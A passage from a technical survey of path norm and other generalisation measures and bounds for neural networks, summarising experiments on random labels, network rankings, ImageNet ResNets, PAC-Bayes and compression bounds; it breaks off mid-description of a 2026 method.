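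In 2018, E and colleagues tested adding the ℓ1 path norm to the training loss. They used depth-2 networks with 10,000 hidden units on the two-class version of MNIST and on two of the ten CIFAR10 classes.

| Data and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Path norm (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10,000 images, no penalty | 100 | 84.5 | 5,800 |
| CIFAR10, 10,000 images, penalty | 87.4 | 86.9 | 14 |
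| MNIST, 60,000 images, no penalty | 100 | 98.8 | 14,200 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images, penalty | 98.1 | 97.8 | 66 |

The penalty cut the path norm by a factor of more than 200 on both datasets and changed test accuracy by no more than 2.4 points. Networks with a small path norm can therefore predict these real labels about as well as networks with a huge one, but training without a penalty did not find such small-norm networks. With only 100 training images, the penalty raised test accuracy from 70.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR10 and lowered it from 78.7% to 74.9% on MNIST. The ratio r/√n grew with network width without the penalty but hardly changed with it.

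Small initial weights may also lead to solutions of low complexity. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) derives a complexity measure other than path norm for very wide depth-2 networks trained by gradient descent without a penalty. On MNIST and CIFAR images, this measure differs significantly between real and random labels.

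## Does path norm track generalisation in trained networks?

The lower limit for random labels leaves open whether, among ordinary trained networks, those with smaller path norms predict better. Several teams have trained networks and measured both path norm and test error. In their 2017 comparison of complexity measures, Neyshabur and colleagues wrote that a good measure should be much lower for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random ones. It should also fall when a wider network generalises better and, among networks that fit the same training data perfectly, be lower for those with lower test error.

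### True labels against random labels

The team trained a version of VGG, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10 subsets of increasing size, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They used stochastic gradient descent without weight decay and trained until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001, so every network had zero training error. Before computing any norm, they merged the batch normalisation into the weights, which leaves the function each network computes unchanged.

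The experiment compared four measures: the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the product of their spectral norms, the ℓ1 path norm and the ℓ2 path norm. Each was divided by the margin that 5% of the training examples fall below, then squared, because the squared values should grow in proportion to the number of training examples, n, when the labels are random.

All four measures were higher for random labels than for true ones, and the gap widened as the training set grew. The difference in growth was largest for the Frobenius product and the ℓ2 path norm. It was smaller for the ℓ1 path norm, even though only the ℓ1 version gives a bound that does not depend on width.

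In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues made the same comparison for a related measure, their spectral complexity, though they did not measure path norm. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with plain stochastic gradient descent and no regularisation. The generalisation gap was about 30 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. The product of spectral norms followed the gap closely, but the Euclidean norm of the weights did not.

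After training, the distribution of margins looked similar for true and random labels. The normalised margins, which divide each margin by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, were clearly smaller for random labels. By this measure, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10, and random labels made the two datasets about equally hard. CIFAR-100 with its true labels was almost as hard as CIFAR-10 with random ones, and the network's test error on CIFAR-100 was high.

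Distinguishing networks trained on random labels from those trained on true labels is a fairly easy test for a complexity measure to pass. A network trained on random labels has to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, which a network trained on true labels need not do, and many quantities will differ between the two. A measure can pass this test and still be useless for choosing between two networks trained on the same true labels.

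### Adding randomly labelled images

Neyshabur's team looked for networks that fit the same correctly labelled images but generalise differently. They took 10,000 CIFAR10 images with true labels and added a "confusion set" of images with random labels. They trained networks on both sets together, varying the size of the confusion set, and every network fitted both sets without error.

Test error and the norms both rose as the confusion set grew. The team concluded that a network's norm can predict how well it generalises. Sharpness, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, was a poor predictor in the same experiment.

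However, adding images to the confusion set raises both the path norm and the test error. It raises the minimum path norm, by the lower limit for random labels, and it raises the test error by teaching the network wrong answers. The result fits the idea that a small norm causes good generalisation, but it would look the same if the norm had no influence.

### Wider networks

Path norm did worse in the width experiment, which has no such confound. The team trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST without regularisation, varying the number of hidden units. A network with 32 hidden units already fitted the training data, but wider networks had a lower test error, so a good measure should have kept falling beyond 32 units.

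All the measures fell as width increased to 128 units. Beyond that, the ℓ1 path norm and the product of Frobenius norms rose with width, even though the wider networks generalised better. The product of spectral norms also rose somewhat beyond 512 units.

The ℓ2 path norm looked better on the plot only because the plot left out the bound's width factor. The capacity bound is proportional to the squared norm times the width of each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the sum of squared path products would have to halve each time the width doubles just to keep the bound constant. With the width factor included, the ℓ2 path norm could not explain the improvement either. Leaving it out did not affect the comparison of true and random labels, because all those networks had the same shape.

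A measure that combined sharpness with the size of the weights also fell as the networks grew to 128 units, but then stopped tracking the test error. Neyshabur and his co-authors concluded that none of the measures they examined could explain everything they observed.

### Ranking thousands of networks

These experiments involved few networks and changed one thing at a time. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They trained every network on true labels because they regarded varying the share of random labels as an artificial change to the dataset that could give misleading results.

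The main set consisted of 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR10. The team tried three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, so that a measure could not succeed merely by reflecting how closely each network had fitted its training data. The team discarded the networks that failed to reach this loss, which made up fewer than 5% of the total.

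They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, τ. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if not. τ is the average over all pairs. Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 14 and 20 points and path norms of 5, 9 and 7. Path norm orders two of the three pairs correctly, so τ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A perfect measure scores 1, a useless one about 0, and one that always gets the order backwards −1. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the right order.

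A high τ can be misleading. Deeper networks in this collection usually had smaller gaps, so a measure can score well by tracking depth alone. Jiang's team calculated that a measure that captured depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore introduced a second score, Ψ. They compute τ within each group of three networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, then average the results for each hyperparameter and then over all seven. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of only 0.11.

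The table shows the scores of path norm and two products of layer norms.

| Hyperparameter varied | Path norm | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.93 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Weight decay | 0.34 | 0.73 | −0.14 |
| Dropout | 0.27 | −0.20 | −0.72 |
| Batch size | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.46 |
| Width | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Optimiser | 0.15 | 0.32 | −0.20 |
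| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.72 |
| Average, Ψ | 0.31 | 0.12 | −0.48 |
| All pairs of networks, τ | 0.37 | −0.30 | −0.56 |

Path norm was the only one of the three measures with a positive score in every row. The product of spectral norms had a negative score in every row, so networks with a larger product usually generalised better. Adding the correction factor from the bound by Bartlett and colleagues hardly helped, giving a τ of −0.54. A measure that separates true from random labels can therefore still rank networks trained on true labels in roughly the wrong order, with those that generalise worse placed ahead of those that generalise better.

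Path norm's lead over the Frobenius product comes mostly from depth. Averaged over the other six hyperparameters, path norm scores 0.21 and the Frobenius product 0.29. The product fails on depth because each extra layer multiplies it by another norm, while the deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps. The team also tested a variant listed as a sum of Frobenius norms. It has the same scores as the product for the other six hyperparameters, but 0.91 instead of −0.91 for depth. This change moves τ from −0.30 to 0.42, above path norm's 0.37. The way a measure scales with depth can therefore determine whether it appears to track generalisation.

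Path norm's τ of 0.37 is also barely higher than the 0.362 obtained from depth alone. Consistent with this, path norm removes about 10% of the uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, but only about 3% when both networks' depths are known.

On the house-number dataset SVHN, path norm had a τ of 0.56 and a Ψ of 0.29, while depth alone had a τ of about 0.62. The products of Frobenius and spectral norms again had negative τ, at −0.50 and −0.56.

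For comparison, Jiang's team ranked the CIFAR10 networks by their true gap after adding random noise to it. With noise of 5 percentage points, this ranking had a τ of 0.44 and a Ψ of 0.26, so path norm did slightly worse on one score and slightly better on the other. The best measure overall was a form of sharpness that scales the disturbance of each weight to the weight's size. It had a τ of 0.48 and a Ψ of 0.52, and it scored 0.76 for learning rate, where path norm's score was close to that of random guessing.

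Path norm's result for dropout is its least certain. The study's main results give 0.27, but its appendix gives −0.19, with an overall Ψ of 0.28 instead of 0.31. Dividing path norm by the margin made little difference, with a Ψ of 0.305. For the other norms, higher dropout tended to go with larger norms and smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what a capacity argument predicts.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In search of robust measures of generalization* (2020), which builds on the data and methods of Jiang's study, that averages over many networks can hide serious failures. They held that a proposed explanation should work under every kind of change, so the worst case matters more than the average, and they found no measure that was reliable throughout. For example, the Frobenius product has a positive Ψ but wrongly orders about 95% of the pairs that differ only in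 depth. Path norm does worst on the learning rate, where its score of 0.05 means that it orders about 52% of pairs correctly.

### Changing only the optimiser or the learning rate

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined this weakness with much larger networks. They argue that many complexity measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can alter the measure drastically while the network's performance stays about the same. Path norm is their leading example because many researchers consider it the strongest norm-based measure.

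Their version is the ℓ2 path norm divided by √n, so it shrinks as the training set grows even if the norm stays constant. From 100 to 50,000 examples, this division alone reduces the measure by a factor of 22. They also report the measure divided by the margin that 10% of training examples fall below.

The main test used ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, trained on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Apart from the number of images, only the optimiser or the learning rate changed.

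With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew, faster than the test error did. With Adam at the same learning rate, path norm was around 0.1 and went up and down as the training set grew. When Zhang and Louis reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, path norm was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and dropped by four orders of magnitude with more data. The test error of the three networks was similar throughout. Dividing path norm by the margin did not remove the differences.

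Path norm also changed after the network had stopped making training errors. With stochastic gradient descent, the network reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, when path norm was near 500, and path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the network reached 100% at about epoch 114, and path norm kept rising afterwards. Over the whole of training with Adam, it grew from about 0.01 to 1. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network's scores grow, and Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies this growth while stochastic gradient descent with momentum dampens it.

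### Harder data and smaller path norms

The most damaging result for path norm concerns label corruption, because comparing true and random labels had been its clearest success. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images from a two-class version of FashionMNIST and corrupted a growing share of the labels. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001, path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as corruption increased. With a learning rate of 0.1, path norm was close to zero and rose. Changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 also reversed the trend with Adam.

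Random labels always gave a larger norm in Neyshabur's experiment, but it used only one optimiser and one learning rate. The reversal, where corrupted labels give a smaller norm, is consistent with the lower limit for random labels. If training on true labels already produces a very large path norm, corrupting the labels can reduce it and still leave it far above that limit.

Corrupting the images instead of the labels gave similar results. The table shows networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images with two classes, either intact or with their pixels shuffled independently at random, which removes any useful signal. Path norm is again the ℓ2 version divided by √n.

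| Network and optimiser | Test error, intact (%) | Path norm, intact | Test error, shuffled (%) | Path norm, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stochastic gradient descent | 2.2 | 2,980 | 46.0 | 117 |
| ResNet-50, Adam | 1.6 | 0.17 | 43.7 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected, stochastic gradient descent | 3.3 | 0.08 | 49.7 | 0.12 |
| Fully connected, Adam | 3.4 | 0.17 | 49.2 | 5.7 |

On intact images, the two ResNet-50 networks differed by 0.6 points in test error but by a factor of about 17,000 in path norm. Shuffling the pixels made the ResNet-50 networks almost useless but reduced their path norms. In the fully connected networks, shuffling increased path norm, as expected if path norm tracks generalisation error, but the network trained with stochastic gradient descent on shuffled images had a smaller path norm than the one trained with Adam on intact images.

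Path norm depended even on the rule for choosing the final network. For ResNet-50 with Adam, picking the checkpoint with the best accuracy instead of the best cross-entropy loss reduced path norm from 0.17 to 0.02, while test error fell from 1.6% to 1.4%.

### How much path norm varies at equal test error

Zhang and Louis also measured the instability over a larger set of networks. They trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, with seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds for each combination. They compared every pair of networks that had the same architecture and dataset and test errors within 1 percentage point of each other, and recorded the factor by which a measure differed between the two. The table gives the typical factor, converted from their logarithmic scores.

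| Measure | Typical factor between two networks with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Euclidean norm of all weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 10²⁰ |
| Product of spectral norms | 10²⁸ |

By this score, path norm is unstable, but far less so than the products of layer norms. The products magnify any change that affects every layer. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR10, the typical factor for the Frobenius product is about 5 × 10¹⁷, or only about 2.3 for each of 50 layers.

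The typical factor for path norm ranges from 1.3 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR10 to 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST. If test errors may differ by up to 5 points, the factor for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST rises to about 50. The random seed alone explains little of this variation.

A measure can be stable without being useful. The number of weights is perfectly stable because training does not change it, but it cannot explain why one trained network generalises better than another of the same shape. Zhang and Louis treat stability as necessary but not sufficient.

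### Objections to the audit

One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because the choice of optimiser affects how well a network generalises. Zhang and Louis agree, and say that a measure should change when the learned function changes in a way that matters. They criticise measures that vary widely while test error and predictions stay almost the same.

In one experiment, Zhang and Louis change the path norm while keeping the predictions exactly the same. In a network that normalises the output of every hidden layer, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. They prove that training such a network with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same function at every step as a matching run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies. The weights become much larger in the second run, which increased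 the path norm of a fully connected network trained on MNIST by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%.

This experiment is less decisive for path norm than for other measures. With batch normalisation, one can merge the normalisation into the weights before computing the norm, as both Neyshabur's and Jiang's teams did. Scaling up the weights then scales up the divisor by the same factor, and the two cancel. How much path norm grows therefore depends on how one handles the normalisation. The changes with optimiser and learning rate are stronger evidence, although networks with similar test errors can compute somewhat different functions.

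Another objection is that researchers have already corrected the naive measures, for example by dividing by the margin or measuring distance from the starting weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested such versions and still found reversals. But their own scores partly support the objection, because a sharpness-based measure that accounts for the size of each weight typically differed by a factor of only 1.09 between networks with nearly equal test error.

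The third objection concerns the alternative that Zhang and Louis prefer, a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. They estimate this probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide networks. The bound rose with label corruption and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 in the right order of difficulty. But it is calculated without using the trained network, so critics can say it is stable only because it ignores everything that training does. Zhang and Louis accept this limit and use the bound as a reference point. They recommend repeating their tests wherever the approximation is poor, and say that if a measure of the trained network succeeded where the approximation failed, this would be evidence in the measure's favour.

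Zhang and Louis also use linear regression to suggest a possible reason for path norm's reversals. Suppose that, of all the solutions that fit the training data exactly, training finds the one with the smallest ℓp norm, for some p between 1 and 2. As the training set grows, that solution's ℓr norm changes steadily if r is less than 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is greater. So for r = 1.5, the norm changes steadily when p = 2 but levels off when p = 1.5. A different optimiser or learning rate may similarly change which solution a deep network reaches, and therefore how path norm depends on the amount of data. Zhang and Louis present this as an analogy, since they have no proof for deep networks.

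### Path norm together with sharpness

Path norm might track generalisation better when combined with sharpness. In 2017 Neyshabur's team found that sharpness alone ranked some networks trained on random labels as simpler than networks trained on true labels, but that sharpness and weight norms together separated the two groups. Jiang's results were less encouraging, since a measure combining worst-case sharpness with the norm of the weights had a Ψ of 0.398, and leaving out the norm changed this only to 0.406.

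Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the problem was combining sharpness and complexity in a single formula. They kept the two measures separate and compared only pairs of networks in which one network was lower on both. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it does not, and it would be about 50% if both measures were irrelevant.

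They combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity: the ℓ2 path norm, the product of spectral norms, the Euclidean norm of all weights, and a function norm, which is the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of images. To make networks of different depths comparable, they took a root of the path norm and of the spectral product, with the degree of the root based on the number of layers. The table shows the contradiction rate in percent, with sharpness measured as the average rise in loss under fairly large random changes to the weights. BN stands for batch normalisation.

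| Networks | Path norm | Spectral product | Norm of all weights | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 | 16.8 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| WideResNet | 4.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet18 without BN | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 without BN | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet without BN | 41.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 31.3 |

Path norm does reasonably well in most rows of the table, but the plain norm of the weights does better in every row, even though rescaling the weights can change it arbitrarily. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the weights' scales balanced in practice, so rescaling matters less. None of the pairs worked well for WideResNet without batch normalisation.

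Much of the success in the table comes from the sharpness measure. When the team measured sharpness by the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, instead of by the loss's rise under large disturbances, the contradiction rate for path norm increased to 61% for ResNet18 and 67% for VGG13, both without batch normalisation. The function norm's rate stayed at about 4% and 5% for the same networks.

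Path norm performed even worse on mixed collections of networks. In four collections that combined architectures, and in some cases optimisers or datasets, its contradiction rate with large disturbances was 17% to 37%, compared with 2% to 7% for the function norm. Path norm had the highest rate of the four complexity measures in three of these collections.

The function norm's lead may be partly due to Cheng's team defining the gap as test loss minus training loss, while most of the other studies compared error rates. With cross-entropy, a wrong prediction adds more to the loss when the scores are larger, so a network with large scores can have a large gap in loss without making more mistakes. This would favour a measure of the size of the scores over path norm, which only limits how large they can be.

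Cheng and colleagues also fitted the gap as a weighted sum of sharpness and complexity. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, the weight on path norm was negative, so the fitted formula predicts a smaller gap for networks with a larger path norm when sharpness is equal.

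## How large the bounds are for real networks

The path-norm bound by Gonon and colleagues covers residual networks, including image classifiers in everyday use. In 2023 they computed it for ResNets trained on ImageNet, and the result was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Other kinds of bound now come within about 8 percentage points of the test error on smaller datasets.

### The path-norm bound on ImageNet

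The bound limits the average gap between test loss and training loss to 4LCrB/√n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss and C grows slowly with the size of the network. For ResNet18, only r depends on how training went. There are n = 1,268,355 training images, and no pixel value exceeds B = 2.64 after normalisation. With C = 9.4, this gives

4CB/√n = 4 × 9.4 × 2.64 / 1,126 = 0.088.

The cross-entropy loss has Lipschitz constant L = √2, so the bound on the gap in loss is about 0.12r, where r is the path norm. The training loss of a ResNet on ImageNet is typically between 1 and 2, so a useful bound should be around 1, which requires r to be below about 10. The bound for the share of wrong predictions is 0.18r/γ, which reaches 100% when r/γ is about 6.

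Gonon's team then computed r for the pretrained ResNet18 that comes with PyTorch. It was 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the bound on the gap in loss is about 10²⁹. Since the bound shrinks as 1/√n, reducing it to 1 would take about 10⁵⁸ times as many images.

| | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4CB/√n | 0.088 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| ℓ1 path norm | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | overflow | overflow | overflow | overflow |
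| ℓ2 path norm | 250 | 110 | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| ℓ4 path norm | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

"Overflow" means that the calculation exceeded about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number the 32-bit format can hold. This is unsurprising because the path norm multiplies weights across layers. ResNet18's path norm amounts to a factor of about 47 per layer, and at that rate 34 layers would give about 10⁵⁷.

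Choosing a larger margin threshold γ does not help. The largest margin on any training image was about 30, so above that value every image counts as an error, and at γ = 30 the bound is still about 10²⁸. The theorem also does not strictly apply to these networks, because they trained on randomly cropped copies of the images. Gonon and colleagues set this aside.

### Pruned networks and other path norms

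To test whether pruned networks have smaller path norms, Gonon's team trained a ResNet18 and removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each convolutional layer. They reset the remaining weights to their values after the fifth epoch, trained again, and repeated the cycle 19 times, which left about 1.4% of the convolutional weights. Each round reduced the path norm by a factor of 3 to 10, and over all the rounds it fell from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷.

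The pruned networks had better test accuracy than the dense one for the first 11 rounds, and accuracy was still far above chance after round 19. This was a single run, but it shows that a ResNet does not need a path norm of 10³⁰ to classify ImageNet well. The bound for the sparsest network is still about 16 orders of magnitude too large.

The theorem holds only for the ℓ1 path norm. The ℓ2 and ℓ4 path norms in the table are much smaller, and for ResNet18 they look almost usable, but they can be small merely because the total is spread over many paths. A million paths with a product of 0.001 each have an ℓ1 path norm of 1,000, an ℓ2 path norm of 1 and an ℓ4 path norm of 0.03. Known bounds that use the ℓ2 path norm include a factor for the width of each hidden layer, which reintroduces the dependence on the number of paths. Gonon and colleagues consider bounds for the other path norms a promising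 direction, but they do not have one.

The ℓ2 path norm also rises from about 10² to almost 10¹¹ as the networks get deeper, although deeper ResNets usually have lower test error on ImageNet. Part of this increase may come from differences in training, because the weights for the three deepest networks belong to a later release than those for the other two. In a separate experiment, the team trained ResNet18 on between half and one thirty-second of the images. The ℓ1 path norm showed no clear trend with the number of images.

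### Where the excess comes from

Gonon and colleagues attribute the looseness of the bounds to the worst-case assumption behind path norm, that all paths are active at once and none cancel. For ResNet18, this assumption allows scores of up to about 3 × 10³⁰, while no training image had a margin much above 30.

The other weaknesses they list are small by comparison. Correcting for the paths that max-pooling switches off would tighten the bound by at most a factor of 9, because ResNet18 has only one such layer. Removing C would tighten it by another factor of 9. The current proof also doesn't use the fact that a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, and a bound that did might be tighter.

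Bounds for shallow networks are much closer to being useful. E and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 60,000 MNIST digits, and the path norms were about 14,200 without a path-norm penalty and 66 with one. With a margin threshold of 1, these give complexity terms of about 48,000 and 225 percentage points. The penalty closes most of the gap, but the bound is still vacuous because it exceeds 100%.

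### Bounds measured from the starting weights

In a wide network, much of the path norm can be present before training starts. Suppose each of m hidden units has incoming weights of norm 1 and an outgoing weight of size 1/√m, a common choice in theoretical work. The path norm, the sum over hidden units of |outgoing weight| times the norm of the incoming weights, is then √m, or 512 for a network with 262,144 hidden units. Lei and Xie exclude this starting value by measuring how far the incoming weights have moved from initialisation.

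Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and any activation function that does not amplify differences. Let p be the path norm measured from the starting weights, ‖a‖ the Euclidean norm of the outgoing weights, and h² the sum over hidden units of the average squared output at the start of training. For a single output, inputs of norm 1 and a loss that changes no faster than the score, the gap is at most of the order of

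(‖a‖h + p) / √n + √( ln(1/δ) / n ),

apart from logarithmic factors, one of which involves the width. The first term is what it would cost to train only the outgoing weights, with the hidden units frozen at their starting values. The second term covers the movement of the hidden units.

Lei and Xie sort the hidden units by how far they have moved from their starting weights. They cannot first rescale every unit, as the usual proof does, because rescaling would change those distances. The units that have barely moved contribute little. The proof groups the others into bands, each reaching twice as far as the one before, and bounds the agreement with random signs within each band. Combining the bands for all the units adds only a logarithm of the number of units. Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound on the complexity of such classes, which matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor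 when Frobenius norms define the class.

They tested the bound on two easy problems, telling 1 from 7 in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR10. The networks had from 64 to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR10. Of the bounds they compared, only theirs stayed below 1 at every width on both datasets. The largest network had more than 200 million weights and was trained on only 13,007 images.

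A bound below 1 can still be worse than guessing, which is wrong half the time with two classes. Training stopped once the training error fell below 10%, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR10, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. The experiments did not include random labels. A network that fits random labels from two classes with a margin of 1 has a gap of about 50 percentage points between training and test error, so its weights would have to move far enough to raise the bound to at least 0.5. The theorem has not been extended to deeper networks.

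### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with random weights, depend on the distance between a distribution of the weights fixed before seeing the data, called the prior, and one chosen after training, called the posterior. The posterior is usually the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. In a version that Yi and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error ≤ average training error + 2√( (2·KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

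Both averages are over the noise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the prior and posterior are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation ν in every weight, the divergence equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2ν². A network that tolerates a lot of noise can therefore have a small divergence even if it has millions of weights. With 60,000 examples, the divergence must stay below about 1,900 for the bound to limit the gap to 50 percentage points.

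In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. They trained the centre and noise level of each weight to make the bound small. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the result as a bound of about 17% on MNIST for a fully connected network with a test error of about 2.5%. The method does not apply to networks trained in the usual way, and Gonon and colleagues note that networks trained with it perform worse. In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the MNIST bound to about 2.3%, with a test error of about 1.4%, partly by using some of the data to choose the prior.

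A PAC-Bayes bound must be vacuous on random labels. If a noisy network fits random labels from two classes, its training error is near 0 and its test error is 50%. A sharper version of the bound uses the relative entropy between the two errors instead of their difference. For this network, it requires a divergence between the posterior and the prior of at least about 0.69n, where n is the number of training examples. For 60,000 examples this is about 41,600 nats, or one bit per label.

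For networks trained in the usual way, Zhang and Louis found that PAC-Bayes measures based on the weights hardly changed when they corrupted the labels. One of the best-regarded measures gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, although the test errors clearly differed. The random-label experiments imply that any valid bound that ignores the labels must be vacuous.

Göring and colleagues suggest that the last layer may be why the bounds are large. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, its accuracy fell to 67%. A classifier that copied the labels of the most similar images, according to the last hidden layer, still reached 84%. The last layer's sensitivity forces the noise to be small, which raises the divergence.

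### Compression bounds

Compression bounds use the bound for countable classes, in which every extra bit in a network's description raises the limit on the gap. With 50,000 images, limiting the gap to 10 percentage points requires a description of at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. A network with a million weights exceeds this even at one bit per weight, so compression methods must find networks with much shorter descriptions.

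*Bound to Disagree* (2026), by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, traces how the method developed. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues shortened the network's description by removing some weights and rounding the rest. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues trained networks along a limited number of directions in the space of weights and rounded the coordinates to a few values. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with a test error of about 1% on MNIST, Göring and colleagues list bounds of about 46% for the 2019 method and 11.6% for the 2022 method. For the 2022 method, they also list bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, where guessing is wrong 90% and 99% of the time.

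Compression bounds become vacuous on random labels because the labels take too many bits to describe. The networks in these bounds have descriptions too short to store such labels.

### Compression bounds for language models

In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the bound to losses that are not simply right or wrong, which language models need. They also combined training along a few directions with LoRA adapters. A later bound by Finzi and colleagues (2025) counts tokens instead of documents. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state its main terms as

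test loss ≤ training loss + c·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√c.

The losses are per token, and the test loss is for slightly smoothed predictions. V is the number of different tokens, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and c is the model's description length in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of training tokens.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens trains on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for making the best use of computing power. At 4 bits per weight, c is 0.14, and the terms without Σ add about 2.0 to the training loss. At 1 bit per weight, they add about 0.64. Guessing all tokens with equal probability gives a loss of 10.8, so both bounds are informative.

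Finzi and colleagues got a bound of about 4 bits by rounding the trained weights. Qiu and colleagues got about 1 bit by describing how to retrain the model instead of describing its weights. At each step, a "student" model generates many candidate batches of text from a known random seed, and a "teacher" model, trained on real data, picks one for the student to train on. The description records only these choices. Recording them takes few bits when the two models make similar predictions, and the total length depends on how much the student learns, not on how many weights it has.

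Their bound was tighter than an idealised version of the 4-bit bound that assumes rounding does no harm. It also improved as models grew and the number of training tokens grew in proportion. Among models at the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. But for the ResNets on ImageNet, the path-norm bound only got worse with size.

The method also distinguishes random data from text. After one pass through 5 billion tokens, a model trained on uniformly random strings had a much shorter description than one trained on text, because it had learned little. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its description grew faster, so the bound was best after about one pass.

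However, the guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher or to a normally trained model. Qiu and colleagues also calculate the length of the description without writing it out, because finding the accepted batches would take time that grows exponentially with the difference between the two models.

### An objection to compression bounds

A tight bound may still not explain why the original network generalises. Zhang and Louis examined the 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues on increasingly large samples of MNIST and CIFAR10. The bound adds a complexity term to the compressed network's training error. That training error was large and rose with sample size until it was close to the compressed network's test error. Ordinary networks often have a training error near zero, so Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound mostly measures how much accuracy the network loses when it is compressed.

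They also found that the length of the description hardly changed with the number of training images on either dataset. A measure of what a network has learned should depend on the amount and difficulty of the data. The length stayed flat partly because the method fixes the number of trained directions in advance.

The bound still holds for the compressed network, which predicts well above chance. But that network cannot fit its training set and makes nearly as many errors there as on new images, a case that classical theory already explains. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues raised a puzzle about networks that fit the training set perfectly.

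The bound by Qiu and colleagues avoids part of this objection, because its description grows as the student learns and grows further when the data repeat. But its guarantee still covers a different model from the one people train.

### The tightest bounds of 2026

Two methods from 2026 bound the error of the trained network itself, without compressing it or adding noise. *Bound to Disagree* trains a second model whose error is easier to bound, then measures how often the two models disagree. Göring and colleagues list this method's bound as 17.4% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with 5.8% test error. Their own method gives a bound of 13.0% for a ResNet-18 with 4.7% test error.

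Göring's team divides the training set into five parts and trains a network on every combination of four. Images in the remaining part are new to that network, so they can serve as a test. The bound adds up three shares:

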